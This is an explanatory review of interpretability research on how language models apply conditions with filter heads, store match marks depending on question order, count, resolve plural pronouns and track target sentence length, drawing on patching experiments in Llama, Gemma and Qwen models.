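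A model may need certain attention heads for a task even if their states don't transfer the computation to another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, dates and times. Removing the selected heads harmed performance, probes could read task information from them, and restoring their original states often repaired the damage. But none of the tested states reliably transferred a computation to a new prompt. In one case, moving a state from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the "addition" answer by 1.21. A state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the increase did not depend on the state coming from an addition prompt.

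Filter heads pass a more demanding test, because moving the condition changes the model's choice to the item that meets it. The difference between changing a score and changing a choice also matters in Llama-70B. Replacing the queries of heads that encode the meaning of multi-token words raised the target's logit by 5.2 on average, but made the target the top item in only 8% of cases. Quirke didn't test filter heads or move queries separately, and doesn't claim that other components lack transferable states.

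### When the question comes first

Llama-70B finds the matching object 99.3% of the time whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first in both prompts, moving queries from one prompt to the other almost stops working. In Gemma-27B, the score drops from 0.824 to 0.055.

When the question comes last, the model reads "Peach" before the condition, so the vectors for "Peach" can't contain any information about it, and the model has to apply the condition after reading the list. When the question comes first, the model can test each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's vectors. Programmers call these strategies lazy and eager evaluation, respectively.

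Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for stored results by erasing them. They replaced each item's vectors with those of the same word in a neutral text with no condition. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last. The second result shows that the replacement itself has little effect on accuracy. It also suggests that filter heads need only general information about each item, which the model can add without access to the question.

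### Planting a mark

A more direct test is to give the wrong item the mark of a match. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' slides, the list is Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey and Knife. Suppose the question comes first and asks for the fruit. The experiment then works as follows:

1. Run a prompt that asks for an animal in a list with "Monkey" in it, and save the vectors of "Monkey" in all layers. They should include a mark that the item matches.
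2. For each other item, run a prompt with a condition that the item doesn't meet. For example, the vectors of "Watch" can come from a prompt that asks for furniture.
3. Run the fruit prompt with all these vectors in place of the originals. Only "Monkey" now has the mark of a match, and "Peach" has lost its own.
4. At one layer at a time, also replace the vectors at the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asks for the vehicle in the same list.

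When the last step replaced vectors in an early layer, where the replacement has little effect by itself, the model consistently chose the planted item, "Monkey". When the replacement was in a late layer, the model chose the source prompt's answer, "Truck", because the vectors at the end already contained that answer. When the question came after the list, planting the mark made almost no difference.

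A monkey is not a fruit, so the model did not just recheck each item against the question. The mark also seems to mean "this item matches" in general, because a mark from an "animal" question works for a "fruit" question. The model maintains the result of applying the condition and reads it later. The experiment is much stronger evidence for stored information than an accuracy curve, but it doesn't locate the mark precisely, because the researchers replaced the item vectors in every layer together.

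When the question comes last, the model must carry the condition from the question to the last token, where filter heads in the middle layers apply it to the items. The condition counts as moved in the strict sense only if the model no longer depends on the vector at "fruit" afterwards. The experiments don't test this, because they never replace the vector at that word alone.

### Both routes at once

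Several results suggest that the model also uses filter heads when the question comes first. After the marks were erased, accuracy was still 46.1%, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five items.

The condition is also still present at the end of the prompt. When the researchers moved the vectors at the last two tokens between prompts with different lists, the item that met the source prompt's condition scored higher than before, whether the question came first or last. This increase occurred in layers 30 to 55, where most of the filter heads are. With the question last, the item overtook the original answer in about 70% of cases. With the question first, its average score never exceeded that of the original answer.

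Moving only the queries gave a similar result in Gemma. Queries from question-first prompts worked in 19% of question-last prompts, while queries from question-last prompts worked in 41% of question-first prompts. So a question-first prompt produces a weak version of the condition, and a stronger version from another prompt can sometimes override the marks.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues against marks as the main mechanism. Across three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, it finds that nearly the same heads contribute most directly to the right answer whether the question comes before or after the options. When the question comes after, the options can't have marks.

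But the same heads could produce the final letter even when different methods have found the option. The post acknowledges this, and also that its list of heads leaves out indirect effects. The planted-mark experiment is better evidence for the question-first case because it tests how changing the suspected information affects the answer. The post's argument does rule out marks as a complete explanation, which agrees with what Sen Sharma and colleagues found.

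Sentence order could matter in the same way for rules. In "All blue things are nice. Dave is blue", the model can infer that Dave is nice as soon as it reads "blue" in the second sentence. If "Dave is blue" comes first, nothing stored at its tokens can depend on the rule. Comparing the two orders would be an easy way to test whether a model applies a rule early or only when it reaches the question.

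### "Some", "how many" and "all"

Two of the list tasks resemble quantified statements. "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?" is existential because it asks whether at least one member of the list has a property. "How many vehicles are in this list?" asks for a count. The selected heads are largely unnecessary for these tasks, since accuracy is 98.6% and 89.8% with the heads removed.

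The existence task is the closest to a question with "some", but its mechanism is unknown. Moving the queries of the heads selected for this task seldom had the expected effect even within the task, so the search may have missed the important heads. Or the model may check for a match at an earlier token, such as the question mark, and pass only "yes" or "no" to the last token. The removal affected heads only at the last token, so it would not have prevented this.

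A yes-or-no task is also harder to test by moving a condition, because the source answer, the destination answer and the target can't all be different. If the replacement should change "No" to "Yes" and the source answer is also "Yes", copying the answer would look the same as moving the condition.

For counting, heads selected on the counting task partly worked for selection tasks, but not the other way round. Sen Sharma and colleagues think that counting shares some components with selection and needs others that they haven't identified. Later studies offer some clues:

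- *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that three of six models accumulate the count across the items, read it from them at mid-depth and then deliver it to the last token. Shifting the count by one at every item changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5.
- *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied counting in long texts. Target items carry a running number that the model forms in shallow layers, and the answer position combines this information into a total.

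A running count could explain why the model can still count after heads at the last token are removed. But in Sen Sharma and colleagues' prompts, the question came after the list, so the model could have a count of vehicles ready only if it kept a separate count for each category it might be asked about.

None of the tasks involves deciding whether all the items meet a condition. A model could answer "Are all of these fruits?" by searching for something that isn't a fruit. In a few examples, the filter heads attend to items that meet a negated condition, but the researchers didn't test this by moving queries.

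These tasks also differ from applying a rule such as "All blue things are nice". "Find the fruit" gives a condition for selecting items, and the model can identify fruits using knowledge from training. The rule adds new information about a class. "Blue" is the closest counterpart to the search condition because it picks out the things the rule covers, while "nice" is the property the model should infer for them. Filter heads might therefore help a model find the blue things in a prompt without representing the predicate "nice". They would also have to use facts stated in the prompt, such as that Dave is blue, instead of knowledge from training.

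### A circuit for plural pronouns

In filter heads, the query at the end of the prompt determines the answer. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, seem to have found the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which it tends to continue with "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", "her" is the more natural continuation.

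Two heads in layer 23 attend from the last token to the people the pronoun could refer to. Replacing their queries with those from the "bike" sentence didn't affect the prediction. Replacing the keys and values at "sister" with those at "bike" made "them" much less likely.

The difference probably comes from the prompts. Both sentences end with the same request for a pronoun, so moving the query from the "bike" sentence adds no new condition. Only the second entity differs, and its information reaches the heads through keys and values. The test is therefore more like swapping the keys of "Peach" and "Watch" than moving the query for "fruit".

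Dang and colleagues also identified a head in layer 17 that affects the value vector at "sister". At the last token, this head attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but in "Mary and her bike" it attends only to "Mary and her". They suggest that it forms the plural group and sends it to the later heads. However, what the head writes at the last token can't reach "sister", which comes earlier. To affect that value vector, the head would have to act at "sister" itself, so its attention pattern at the last token doesn't explain the effect.

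### Where a countdown reads its target

The clearest example of information that stays at one token until a particular layer comes from a different task, writing sentences of a given length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts like "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'".

To find where the model stores the target length, they started with a prompt for a longer sentence, say 12 words, and stopped the output just before its tenth word. They then replaced the vector at "-word" with the one from a 10-word prompt, one layer at a time. If the vector contained the target length and the model still used it, the model should end the sentence with "telescope".

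Replacements at about layers 4 to 18 sharply raised the score of "telescope", while later ones left it almost at its original level. Information about the length thus reaches "-word" around layer 4, stays there, and has no further effect from that token after layer 18. We would expect this late drop if the model maintains the information and then reads it. The curves for "all", by contrast, are flat at 40%.

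Dunefsky and colleagues also identified the heads that read the length. In layer 18, only three heads write a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later tokens. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their keys represent the target length and their queries represent the current position. For two of the heads, keys and queries match best when the position is about equal to the target length. The researchers found the heads by the size of their outputs, not by removing them, so the model may have other ways to keep track of length.

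The model can also infer a length from context. When a prompt contains several strings of equal length, it stores their length at the mark that closes each string. Replacing the vectors at the closing marks of two earlier strings with those from shorter strings made the model end the next string at roughly the shorter length.

Layer 18 is the last layer to use the length stored at "-word" in a single pass. But the model runs all its layers again for each token it writes, so these heads can read the length many times, always in the same layer. When the model answers with one token, such as True or False, it has only one pass at the final token to read the predicate.
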